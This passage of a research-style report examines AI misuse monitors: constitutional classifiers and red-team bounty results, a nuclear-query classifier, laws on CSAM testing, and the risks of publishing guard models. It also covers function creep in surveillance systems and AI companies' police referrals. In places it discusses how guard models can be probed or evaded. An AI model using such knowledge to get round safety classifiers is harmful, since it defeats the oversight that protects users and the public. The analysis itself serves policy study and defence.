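It also creates a model without the usual safety training and a collection of harmful answers, both of which a thief might want. The answers can be only as accurate as the model that writes them, so the collection probably becomes more dangerous as models improve. The constitution is much less sensitive because it names subjects without explaining how to do anything. Sharma and colleagues published their constitutions in full but withheld some details of the training.

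In automated tests, a Claude model with these classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% without the classifiers. They increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Anthropic had also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. Nobody obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later, more practical version, so this result doesn't show how well the later version would withstand determined attackers.

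The 2026 successor uses the same kind of synthetic data. Cunningham and colleagues report that it uses one-fortieth of the compute of a baseline they had built, which used about 50% more than the previous generation. Combined with the 2025 figure, this suggests that the new system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, though the estimate is rough because the classifiers were built on different models. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no single attack got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. Experts outside the reward programme had defeated an intermediate version, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

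### A nuclear classifier built without the secrets

A company may not know which facts about nuclear weapons are dangerous, and the officials who know can't tell the company. Anthropic worked around this with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency began testing Claude in April 2024, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

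After a year of tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, as it explains in *Nuclear safeguards for AI*.

Neither side could share realistic test material, because NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' chats. Anthropic therefore generated test prompts from examples that NNSA supplied, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. It announced the finished tool in August 2025,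 as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries in the test and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its verdicts were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. If the test used 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts would make no errors on 80 of them about one time in eleven. The test therefore provides little evidence about false alarms in real use, where almost every conversation is harmless.

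The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. Anthropic says a second tool, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but the testers' prompts were deliberately alarming, and Anthropic hasn't published detection or false alarm rates for real traffic.

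The NNSA project shows that a government can help build a monitor without giving the company its most dangerous knowledge. If the classifier leaked, it could expose only what Anthropic had put into it. The drawback is that outsiders cannot easily judge whether NNSA chose the right signs for its list, or whether those signs will flag students and historians.

### Child abuse images, which few people may hold

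Generating examples is much less useful against CSAM because the generated pictures are usually illegal too. In Britain it is a crime to make, possess or distribute them (UK Government, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, 2026). In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech protects some AI-generated material but not, for example, faked pornographic pictures of teenage girls, according to *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024). *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts an American decision with British law.

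Very few organisations may lawfully keep a collection of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). British police store images they find during investigations in the Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of files. In the United States, NCMEC was the only group with federal authorisation to handle CSAM as of September 2025, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Companies that report material to NCMEC must preserve their reports for a year.

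These restrictions keep the material away from people who might misuse it or suffer from seeing it, but they also make it harder for builders to study a detector's mistakes and improve it. Thorn, the non-profit that supplies OpenAI with fingerprints, also builds classifiers. When one performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review the images. David Rust-Smith, a Thorn engineer, told Mithani that this slows the work. He added that Thorn would do more of its own testing of AI models if it knew which parts were legally risky.

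Britain has begun to relax its laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) so that authorised testers can check whether AI models can produce it. Reports of AI-generated CSAM to the Internet Watch Foundation rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The Home Office acknowledged in the *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025 that the law blocked companies from testing whether their models could produce such images, or exposed them to serious legal risk. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a legal defence for testers they have authorised, who could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

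That power took effect on 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect anyone by itself. Ministers must first make regulations, which Parliament has to approve, and then authorise individual testers. They can attach conditions to an authorisation, make breaking those conditions an offence punishable by a fine, and withdraw the authorisation. Parliament doesn't vote on who is authorised. The Home Office argues that choosing testers is an administrative matter and that ministers may need to act quickly.

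As worded, the defence also appears not to cover training a classifier to recognise abuse images, which limits its value to misuse monitors. The Act defines testing as finding out whether technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to create it, so the defence covers tests of image generators. Safer generators would still reduce the new material that monitors have to find.

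The same Act criminalises making, possessing or supplying software, including AI models, designed or adapted to create child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence had not come into force by August 2026. It has defences for preventing or investigating crime, and for the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The law distinguishes models adapted to produce the material from those that only detect it.

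The United States had no equivalent federal protection for testers when Mithani wrote. Arkansas exempts testing from its own law, but that doesn't protect anyone from federal prosecution. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow exemption. She told Mithani that the Department of Justice could instead promise publicly not to prosecute honest testers, as it did for computer security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. She called for immediate congressional hearings after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page.

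An exemption could attract offenders posing as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting it to a company's employees and contractors. This would exclude casual impostors but also independent researchers, and it wouldn't stop an offender who already works for a company. Britain's system of individual authorisation gives the government more control, but it lets ministers decide who may examine these models.

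### Publishing a guard model

No such law prevents a company from publishing an ordinary guard model, and several have done so. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) give arguments for and against publishing such models. They built LLaDA-Guard, which can identify the words in a message that raised its score. This could help a company explain a refusal to a user who thinks it was a mistake.

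The researchers warn that the same information could help someone find which parts of a message trigger enforcement and change them to avoid it. A guard model could also help someone generate attacks. They add that a government or company with bad policies could use such a model for censorship or surveillance.

However, their own study shows the value of publication. Because other developers had released their guard models, Lek and colleagues could test 12 of them alongside their own. One test used harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The table compares the results with each model's average F1 score on other tests. F1 combines the share of harmful content a model caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 100.

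| Guard model | Harmless questions correctly cleared | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 98% | 36 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 95% | 78 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 88% | 85 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 80% | 83 |
| WildGuard | 77% | 85 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28% | 70 |

A company that chose Granite Guardian 2B without seeing such a test might flag most of its users' innocent questions about killing mosquitoes. One that chose ShieldGemma for its low false-alarm rate would miss much of the harmful content, at least at the standard threshold the researchers used.

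Another test paired each of 250 harmless answers with a harmless question and then with a dangerous one. A guard model asked to judge only the answer should give the same verdict both times. Qwen3Guard flagged the answers 42 percentage points more often when the question was dangerous. A company relying on Qwen3Guard could wrongly record that its AI had given harmful help.

Lek and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own model was better, and its lead over WildGuard was only 84.9 to 84.8. They tested mainly in English. But anyone can download the other models and repeat the comparison, which isn't possible with a company's private classifier.

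Private classifiers can still receive some outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving testers from the American and British governments' AI institutes access to its classifiers. The testers found weaknesses before and after deployment, and Anthropic used their findings to strengthen the classifiers. A company can therefore have selected testers find serious flaws without giving every attacker a copy to practise on. Independent researchers would need access too, because government testing offers less reassurance about censorship when a government might itself ask for political speech to be flagged.

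Keeping guard models private would do little to prevent censorship, because a censor could instead give a general language model a written policy to enforce. Secrecy offers more protection against evasion and deliberately triggered false alarms, since the altered pictures Shi and colleagues made for one guard model rarely fooled another. The case for publication is strongest for general guard models that deal with insults or violent language, and weakest for classifiers that guard against weapons, where one successful evasion could do far more harm.

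Deciding who sees detailed scores is separate from deciding whether to publish the model. A company could show the scores to the staff who handle appeals and give the user only a general reason for the refusal. This would make probing harder, but a user with an innocent question would have less information to challenge the decision with.

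## The historical record of monitoring systems extended or taken over

Keeping a classifier private makes it harder to attack, but its owner can still put it to new uses, or be ordered to by a court. In 2011 an English judge ordered the telecoms company BT to block a film-piracy site, and BT did so with Cleanfeed, a filter it had been using to block websites showing child sexual abuse. Past cases like this can show who makes such decisions and how, which laboratory experiments can't.

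### What counts as function creep

Koops (2021) observed in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defined function creep as a change in a data-processing system's proper work that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". This means the system starts doing a different kind of job, but the change looks like a continuation of the old one. For Koops, this separates function creep from innovation. People object both to the new job and to the failure to treat it as new and debate it.

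Koops's definition of function creep suggests asking what a system was for, what it is for now, who decided on the change, and whether the public had a say. If a parliament openly debates a new use and votes for it, the decision may be unwise, but it isn't function creep under this definition.

*Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Naarttijärvi, 2022) describes a related change that these questions can miss. A government gets approval for a surveillance power by accepting strict limits on it. Later, someone argues that the limits make the power ineffective, and the government weakens them, though the power's purpose stays largely the same. When a company keeps its misuse monitor but changes its criteria for reporting users to the police, as OpenAI has done, the change is closer to this than to function creep.

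### From abuse sites to piracy and counterfeit watches

The piracy site Newzbin2 helped its members reassemble films from files posted on discussion forums. Six film studios had won a case against its predecessor, but the nearly identical Newzbin2 then appeared outside the court's reach, so the studios asked the court to make BT block it. BT objected that it was only a carrier, that it had no knowledge of particular infringements, that EU law forbade courts to impose general monitoring on internet providers, and that the order would breach the right to free expression. The judge rejected every objection and BT chose not to appeal, according to *Court Requires ISP to Block Access to Site* (Prosser, 2011).

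BT's existing filter, Cleanfeed, shaped the order. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) reports that the studios' draft let BT comply by using Cleanfeed and didn't require closer inspection of customers' traffic. SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) describes the final version, which applied to customers whose connections Cleanfeed already covered. The studios saw the case as a test and planned to seek similar orders against Britain's other large providers.

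Three years later, the owners of Cartier, Montblanc and IWC obtained orders against websites selling counterfeits. Copyright owners could rely on a specific provision for blocking orders, but trade-mark owners had no equivalent. The judge instead used the court's general power to grant injunctions (Antoniou, 2018, *Supreme Court rules on ISPs' liability for website blocking fees*).

The dispute over who should pay for the blocking reached the Supreme Court in 2018. BT alone had spent more than a million pounds on its original blocking system, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Cartier v BT*. The court observed that providers would have had most of the costs of buying and running such systems anyway, for example to block child abuse images. This helps explain why filters are extended to new uses, since adding one costs little once the equipment is in place. The court did make the trade-mark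 owners pay the extra cost of carrying out and updating their orders, so those who request a new use bear some of its cost.

Judged by the four questions, this is a milder case of function creep than it first appears. The purpose clearly changed, but judges made the decisions in public after hearing the providers' objections, and published their reasons. Piracy and counterfeiting were already unlawful. The step from copyright to trade marks is the weakest point, because the court took it without a law written for that purpose.

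### New lists, hidden lists and a police request

Image fingerprinting also spread beyond CSAM. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. The companies decided this themselves, without a vote by any legislature, while European governments were pressing them to remove such material faster. In 2021 Reuters reported that the organisation running the database would add attackers' manifestos and material from far-right militias. Such categories are harder to apply than CSAM because the same video can be propaganda in one post and news or evidence in another.

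Nobody had to alter the list of abuse material in either case. The studios supplied their own addresses for BT to block, and the technology companies built a separate database. *Bugs in our Pockets* predicted that governments would demand changes to a scanner's list, but here people reused the method with a new list. Outsiders can notice a new list more easily than changes to an existing one, because someone has to announce the new list or at least enforce it.

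WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, is a more troubling example because users could not have known about the second use. In *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), Jeffrey Knockel and colleagues at the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, sent politically sensitive files between accounts registered outside China. WeChat delivered them normally, but afterwards it blocked files with the same fingerprints between accounts registered in China. WeChat was therefore analysing international users' files to expand its censorship of Chinese users.

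The company made that decision without telling the people whose files it used. The researchers could detect it only because a file that should have arrived did not. If WeChat had only recorded who sent the files, the same experiment would have found nothing.

Sometimes the pressure for a new use begins before a system exists. In 2023 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network reported on a July 2022 meeting between Europol, the EU's police agency, and the European Commission, which had just proposed a law on scanning for child sexual abuse. According to the minutes, Europol's officials wanted to receive all the resulting data unfiltered, including innocent images, and suggested that detection would be useful against other crimes too. The Commission's officials replied that they should be realistic, given how sensitive the proposal was. This is evidence that a police agency wanted a wider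 system, but not that anyone built one. The proposal still hasn't become law.

### Europe's temporary exception

Companies were scanning messages for abuse material long before the EU proposed requiring it. When EU privacy rules for phone calls and texts began to cover messaging apps in December 2020, the scanning risked becoming illegal. The EU passed interim rules in 2021 that let companies continue voluntarily, and later extended them to April 2026.

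In May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law that went much further. It would have let national authorities compel services to scan, including those with end-to-end encryption, as Article 19's *Joint statement on the dangers of the EU's proposed regulation* (2022) warned the next day. Encrypted services would have had to use client-side scanning.

Supporters saw much less of a change. Terre des Hommes' *We support the draft Regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2023), a letter from child-protection groups, argues that major parts of the law "merely seek to make permanent" what some companies had done since at least 2009, with more transparency and accountability. Koops's definition is meant to expose this kind of disagreement. The letter's argument is reasonable for unencrypted services that already scanned, but forcing an encrypted service to install a scanner on its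 users' phones would have been a different kind of change.

Opposition gradually narrowed the proposal. In 2023 the European Parliament insisted that scanning orders be time-limited, used only as a last resort, and approved by a judicial authority. The Council, which represents the national governments, took longer to agree. A July 2025 draft removed text and audio from the scanning requirement but kept images and web links. That November the Council abandoned compulsory scanning in favour of voluntary scanning. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) say the new version would still penalise services that don't volunteer.

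While these talks continued, the Parliament rejected the automated assessment of unknown material by a single vote in March 2026, and the interim legal exception lapsed on 3 April. Two days earlier, child-protection groups had warned of consequences "from day one" in IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework* (2026). Several large companies kept scanning anyway, which Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026) calls illegal from April at the latest.

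The exception returned in July. Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, got it through the chamber with what *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) describes as a political manoeuvre. *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the new version, Regulation 2026/1881, lasts until 3 April 2028 and still exempts end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal.

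### The talks of late 2026

The Parliament accepts compulsory scanning, but only of suspects, while the Council opposes making scanning compulsory but would let companies scan everyone.

| Position | Would companies have to scan? | Whose messages? | For what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2022 | Yes, if ordered | All users of a service | Known and new material, and grooming |
| Parliament, late 2026 | Yes, if a judge approves | Specific suspects | Known material |
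| Council, late 2026 | No, they could choose | All users of a service that chooses to scan | Governments disagree |

At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover new material and grooming as well as known images, according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November that anoni.net summarises in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). France and Hungary call grooming a red line. Other governments would include new material but not grooming, and some want to scan only for known material.

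The interim rules already allow roughly the same scope, as *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) notes, although opponents often present the proposal as an expansion. The change would be to make a temporary exception permanent. The scope still matters technically, because recognising grooming requires a classifier that reads conversations.

The sixth round of talks, on 29 September, brought no agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). This was partly because the Council's negotiators had no mandate to accept searches aimed only at suspects, according to Alexandersson's summary of the Council's note on that round. Some governments might accept other limits, such as written search plans and reviews after the fact, provided these didn't hinder or delay voluntary scanning.

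The negotiations narrowed the proposal on encryption, however. By late May the institutions had provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content from the law, which would rule out the client-side scanning in the original proposal. France's representative described this as a concession to the Parliament.

That agreement may not last. On 2 December Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported that the German Bar Association had warned about a leaked proposal by Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency. The proposal would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association fears that companies could then scan messages on users' phones before encryption. The scanning would still be meant to find child sexual abuse, so the proposal fits Naarttijärvi's safeguard rollback better than function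 creep.

National ambassadors met the same day to discuss a new negotiating mandate. Reuter reported on the meeting that afternoon without giving a result, and wrote that the next talks, due on 8 December, were far from certain to succeed. If they fail, the interim rules will continue until April 2028.

The public has had more say here than over WeChat or the terrorism database. Elected politicians have voted repeatedly, and campaigners on both sides have influenced the text. But much of what outsiders know about the governments' current positions comes from leaked documents, and a vote that failed in March succeeded in July after the procedure changed. Meister reports that the Council's own lawyers consider scanning private communications without suspicion unlawful, and that they objected to the compromise under discussion in June for the same reason.

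So far, the law has covered only child sexual abuse. In November 2025, Italy feared that voluntary scanning could later cover other crimes, according to a leaked memo described by Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. Europol's comments in 2022 make that fear reasonable, but no published draft extends scanning to other crimes.

### The scientists' letters

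Researchers have opposed the proposal in a series of open letters. The first, published in July 2023 with more than 300 signatories from 32 countries, soon had more than 450. Two signatories, Troncoso and Preneel (2023), wrote that the technology was "simply not there yet" and that Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible, had replied to claims the letter never made. Nearly 500 researchers signed another letter in September 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*.

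The most important technical claim in the September letter, which Muffett quotes, is that no filter can detect known and new CSAM among hundreds of millions of users "with an acceptable level of accuracy". This is most convincing for new material and for text. If a grooming classifier wrongly flagged only one message in 10,000, a service carrying a billion messages a day would produce 100,000 false alarms daily. The claim is less convincing for known images, where false matches were common among portraits but very rare among the ordinary photos Apple tested. The acceptable error rate also depends on what happens after a match and on how much harm one thinks the scanning prevents.

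In a smaller letter in November 2025, 18 scientists welcomed the Council's decision to drop mandatory scanning on users' devices but warned that the rest of the text still carried serious risks without clear benefits, as heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts* reports. Nearly 600 researchers then signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning before the ambassadors' meeting of December 2026, according to Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*.

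The growing number of signatures shows that concern is widespread among security researchers, but it adds little evidence about how scanning performs, because most signatories haven't tested a scanner. Experts in cryptography also have no special authority on how to weigh privacy against child protection. The Phoenix 11, a group of survivors whose abuse was recorded, complained in *We Are Those Children* that, as far as they could tell, the scientists behind the 2023 letter hadn't consulted survivors.

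### When outsiders take over

Everyone who extended these systems had some authority over them. Intruders, who need no authority, have repeatedly targeted systems built to watch or check people.

In the classic case, unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network in 2004 and 2005, including the prime minister's. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the operation. The network's exchanges contained functions for court-ordered wiretaps, but Vodafone hadn't installed the management software that normally controls those functions and records each tap. The intruders planted software that secretly switched the functions on and copied calls to other phones. The taps ran for months, until a fault in text messaging led engineers to the hidden code.

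An unused monitoring function can be more dangerous than one in daily use. Vodafone's network could copy calls but did not keep the records that would have exposed an unauthorised tap. A company creates the same gap if it adds a way to read users' conversations and leaves access logs for later.

Twenty years later, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into several American telecoms companies, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in November 2024 that the hackers had stolen call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

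Only part of the breach can be blamed on wiretapping systems. Telecoms companies keep call records for billing and to run their networks, so a thief would have found data to steal without those systems. But the information about court orders existed only because of surveillance. An AI company's list of flagged accounts likewise exists only because of monitoring, and it would show an intruder whom the company suspected and of what, as well as private conversations.

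A smaller breach at Discord, a chat platform, more closely resembles the case of AI monitoring. In October 2025, Discord announced that someone had accessed a system used by its customer-service supplier and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The supplier used these photos to review appeals about age. Many people whom an age check has wrongly classified as children can correct the mistake only by proving their age.

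Correcting a safety check's errors can thus create its most sensitive records. The same could happen when someone appeals a chatbot ban and has to explain a private conversation or prove who they are. Removing the appeal would leave the mistake in place. Deleting the documents once a reviewer has decided the case would reduce what a thief could take.

### Judging a method that starts from failures

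All of these cases are on record because something went wrong or someone objected. Systems that kept to their original job are rarely written about. The cases therefore show that extension and takeover happen, and how, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

That limits what one can conclude about function creep in general. An essay published by the AI Now Institute criticises definitions like Koops's for treating function creep as an exception, and argues that it is how algorithmic systems normally operate because they are so easy to change. They are easy to change, as the experiments on image scanners also showed. But to show that repurposing is normal, one would need to follow a full set of systems, such as every national web filter introduced in a given decade, including any that were never repurposed.

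The lists of known abuse images are probably the best candidate for a monitoring tool that has kept to its purpose. The organisations that keep them have a narrow mission, and the company reviewers Levy and Robinson rely on would probably notice a political image. But without outside audits, a few improper entries might never have been found.

The EU's interim rules provide firmer evidence because anyone can read them. Since 2021 they have covered only child sexual abuse, and after two renewals they still don't apply to encrypted messages. They have stayed this narrow partly because the law names the offence it covers, so adding another would take new legislation. The Parliament can also refuse to agree, and it made protecting encryption a condition for discussing detection at all. Its negotiators expect courts to strike down any text that permits mass surveillance, which gives them a reason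 to refuse.

An expiry date also helped by forcing politicians to decide again whether they wanted the scanning, but it was less effective at stopping the scanning. When the rules allowing it lapsed in April 2026, Google and others said they would continue, and the EU made it lawful again three months later.

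## AI monitors in use, from flag to police report

A law can allow a company to scan conversations, but someone at the company still has to decide what to do when the software flags one. In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers considered telling the police about a ChatGPT user whose account had triggered a warning about violence. They banned the account but didn't contact the police. Eight months later, the user carried out one of the worst mass shootings in Canadian history.

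### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI explained its handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026. According to O'Leary, who signed it, an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They found the rule-breaking clear enough for a ban but didn't refer the case to the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's test at the time. The letter doesn't describe what the user had written.

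Canadian police alleged that in February 2026 the 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed. OpenAI then shared the second account with the police.

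The automated flag worked, at least in June 2025. The failures came later, when reviewers applied a narrow test for referral and OpenAI did not notice the second account. A more sensitive classifier would have fixed neither problem, although OpenAI also promised to reassess its detection thresholds periodically.

OpenAI has since loosened the test. Its reviewers can now refer someone to police even if that person hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the banned account if it discovered the account today. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* reports that Canada's justice minister had warned of new regulation if OpenAI didn't act quickly.

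That assurance is hard to evaluate because OpenAI wrote it knowing how the case had ended, and it hasn't said how many other accounts from June 2025 would meet the new test. If only five would, the old test was plainly too strict, but if 50,000 would, the police would have had to find one future killer among many people who never hurt anyone.

### What the police can add, and what a mistake costs

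Police can find out things that a company can't confirm from a user's chats, such as whether the user owns a gun or has already threatened somebody. One ChatGPT user in Palm Beach County, Florida, repeatedly wrote about planning to hurt a former girlfriend, so OpenAI alerted the FBI. Local police identified the woman and found that the user had been sending her anonymous messages, which OpenAI's reviewers could not have established from the chats alone. The user pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*.

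Early reports also give the police time, which in the Tumbler Ridge case would have been eight months. Banning an account doesn't change what the person intends to do, and it may leave the company knowing less about them. But nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the killings. The police would have received conversations in which trained reviewers saw no imminent plan, and they might have had no grounds to act.

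A case in Brazil shows the harm that reporting users to the police may cause. The authorities there arrested a 36-year-old farmer and accused him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August 2026 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

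If the lawyer is right about the replies, investigators had only half of the conversation. The missing half might have shown that the man was writing fiction, or it might have made things look worse. OpenAI relies on reviewers to judge a flag in context, and that safeguard is weaker if the referral omits the context. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI cites the case as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. The case could equally turn out to be a false positive, and so far the public has no way to tell.

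Besides banning a user or calling the police, a company can alert someone close to the user. OpenAI already notifies some parents when its reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats, and in April 2026 it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Such measures suit users who are themselves in danger but are poorly suited to threats against others, since the trusted contact might be the person under threat.

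### Arrests in Florida and Israel

According to an arrest report, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she intended to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. Early the next morning she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun. Deputies detained her at home, and the authorities charged her with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the sheriff as saying she had used the chatbot like a "diary".

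The arrest report also says that Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and that human reviewers judged them serious and contacted law enforcement. This account is plausible because Anthropic's policy allows it to disclose data in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not publicly confirmed it.

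Much less is clear about the Israeli case. Police arrested a 41-year-old man from Katzrin after receiving information that he had told an AI chatbot he might kill his wife. Officers seized a gun he owned legally, and his wife told them he had threatened to murder her. As of 29 November 2026, he faced two counts of making threats, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli man indicted after asking AI chatbot how to kill wife*. The police haven't explained how they got the conversation.

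News outlets disagree on which chatbot it was. Israelinfo's Russian-language report on the indictment named ChatGPT, but its only apparent basis for suspecting OpenAI was a police statement that the alert came from an "international" body. A commentary in the Hebrew-language Zman Israel (2026) named Claude and cited the indictment. The indictment is the better source, but neither attribution comes from a company. The case against him rests on the wife's testimony as well as the chat.

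Anthropic confirmed a referral in San Francisco. In August 2026 a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. He made the threat on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. A spokesperson said the process had worked as intended. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the user said he had been joking, and that by 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. More than three days is a long delay if the danger was imminent, but the published timeline doesn't show when a reviewer first saw the message.

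A similar case followed in South Korea, where a man threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude. Anthropic passed his messages and data to the FBI, and South Korean police later visited him. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* reported that the police found no dangerous materials. Neither this finding nor the Florida woman's arrest shows whether the person involved would have attacked anyone.

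In both cases, the company deciding whether a threat was credible was also the target of that threat. Anthropic can hardly ignore threats against its own staff, but it has an obvious reason to err on the side of reporting them. Brinsa notes that Anthropic hasn't published a threshold for reporting threats. Publishing one would let outsiders check whether it treats threats against other people the same way.

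### What the companies publish

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell how much the changes after Tumbler Ridge increased the number. It also did not say how many referrals led to arrests or how many the police considered unfounded.

US law requires reports of CSAM, and these are far more numerous than violence referrals. OpenAI made 126,597 CSAM reports in the first half of 2026, a monthly rate about 300 times that of violence referrals in the third quarter. OpenAI says several reports may concern the same user or picture, so the total is not a count of offenders.

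Anthropic's transparency page doesn't give the number of referrals. It does give the numbers of bans and appeals, which grew quickly over three consecutive half-years.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Successful appeals | Items reported to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 613 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 5,005 |
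| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 15,079 |

The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled in the latest period, but the figures don't show why. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. About nine in ten appeals fail, which could mean that Anthropic was right to ban those people, or that appeals are nearly useless, as the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026) called them.

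The growth in reports to NCMEC also has more than one cause. In August 2025 Anthropic mentioned only matching against known material, and by January 2026 it was also using classifiers. But matching alone produced 12,614 reports in the first half of 2026, about 20 times the total a year earlier, so the new classifiers explain only a small part of the increase.

The missing numbers are the ones that would show how well the monitors work. Neither company's main transparency page gives the number of accounts its software flags or the share of flags that reviewers dismiss. There is also no error rate for violence referrals, and no estimate of how many real threats the monitors miss. (Both companies file separate, more detailed reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the services to which that law applies.)

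OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. It has committed to including "relevant data", but not to any particular measure. Rijo observes that this leaves the company to decide which findings are meaningful.

### A billion users and a thousand real threats

An example with invented numbers shows why the missing error rates matter. Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, and 1,000 of them are really planning an attack in a given year. The company's classifier is excellent, detecting 99% of the real threats and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else.

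If 1,000 of a billion users were dangerous, a monitor that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 dangerous users and about a million others. About one flag in a thousand would be correct.

In general, if b is the share of users who are dangerous, d the share of those the classifier detects and f the share of harmless users it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

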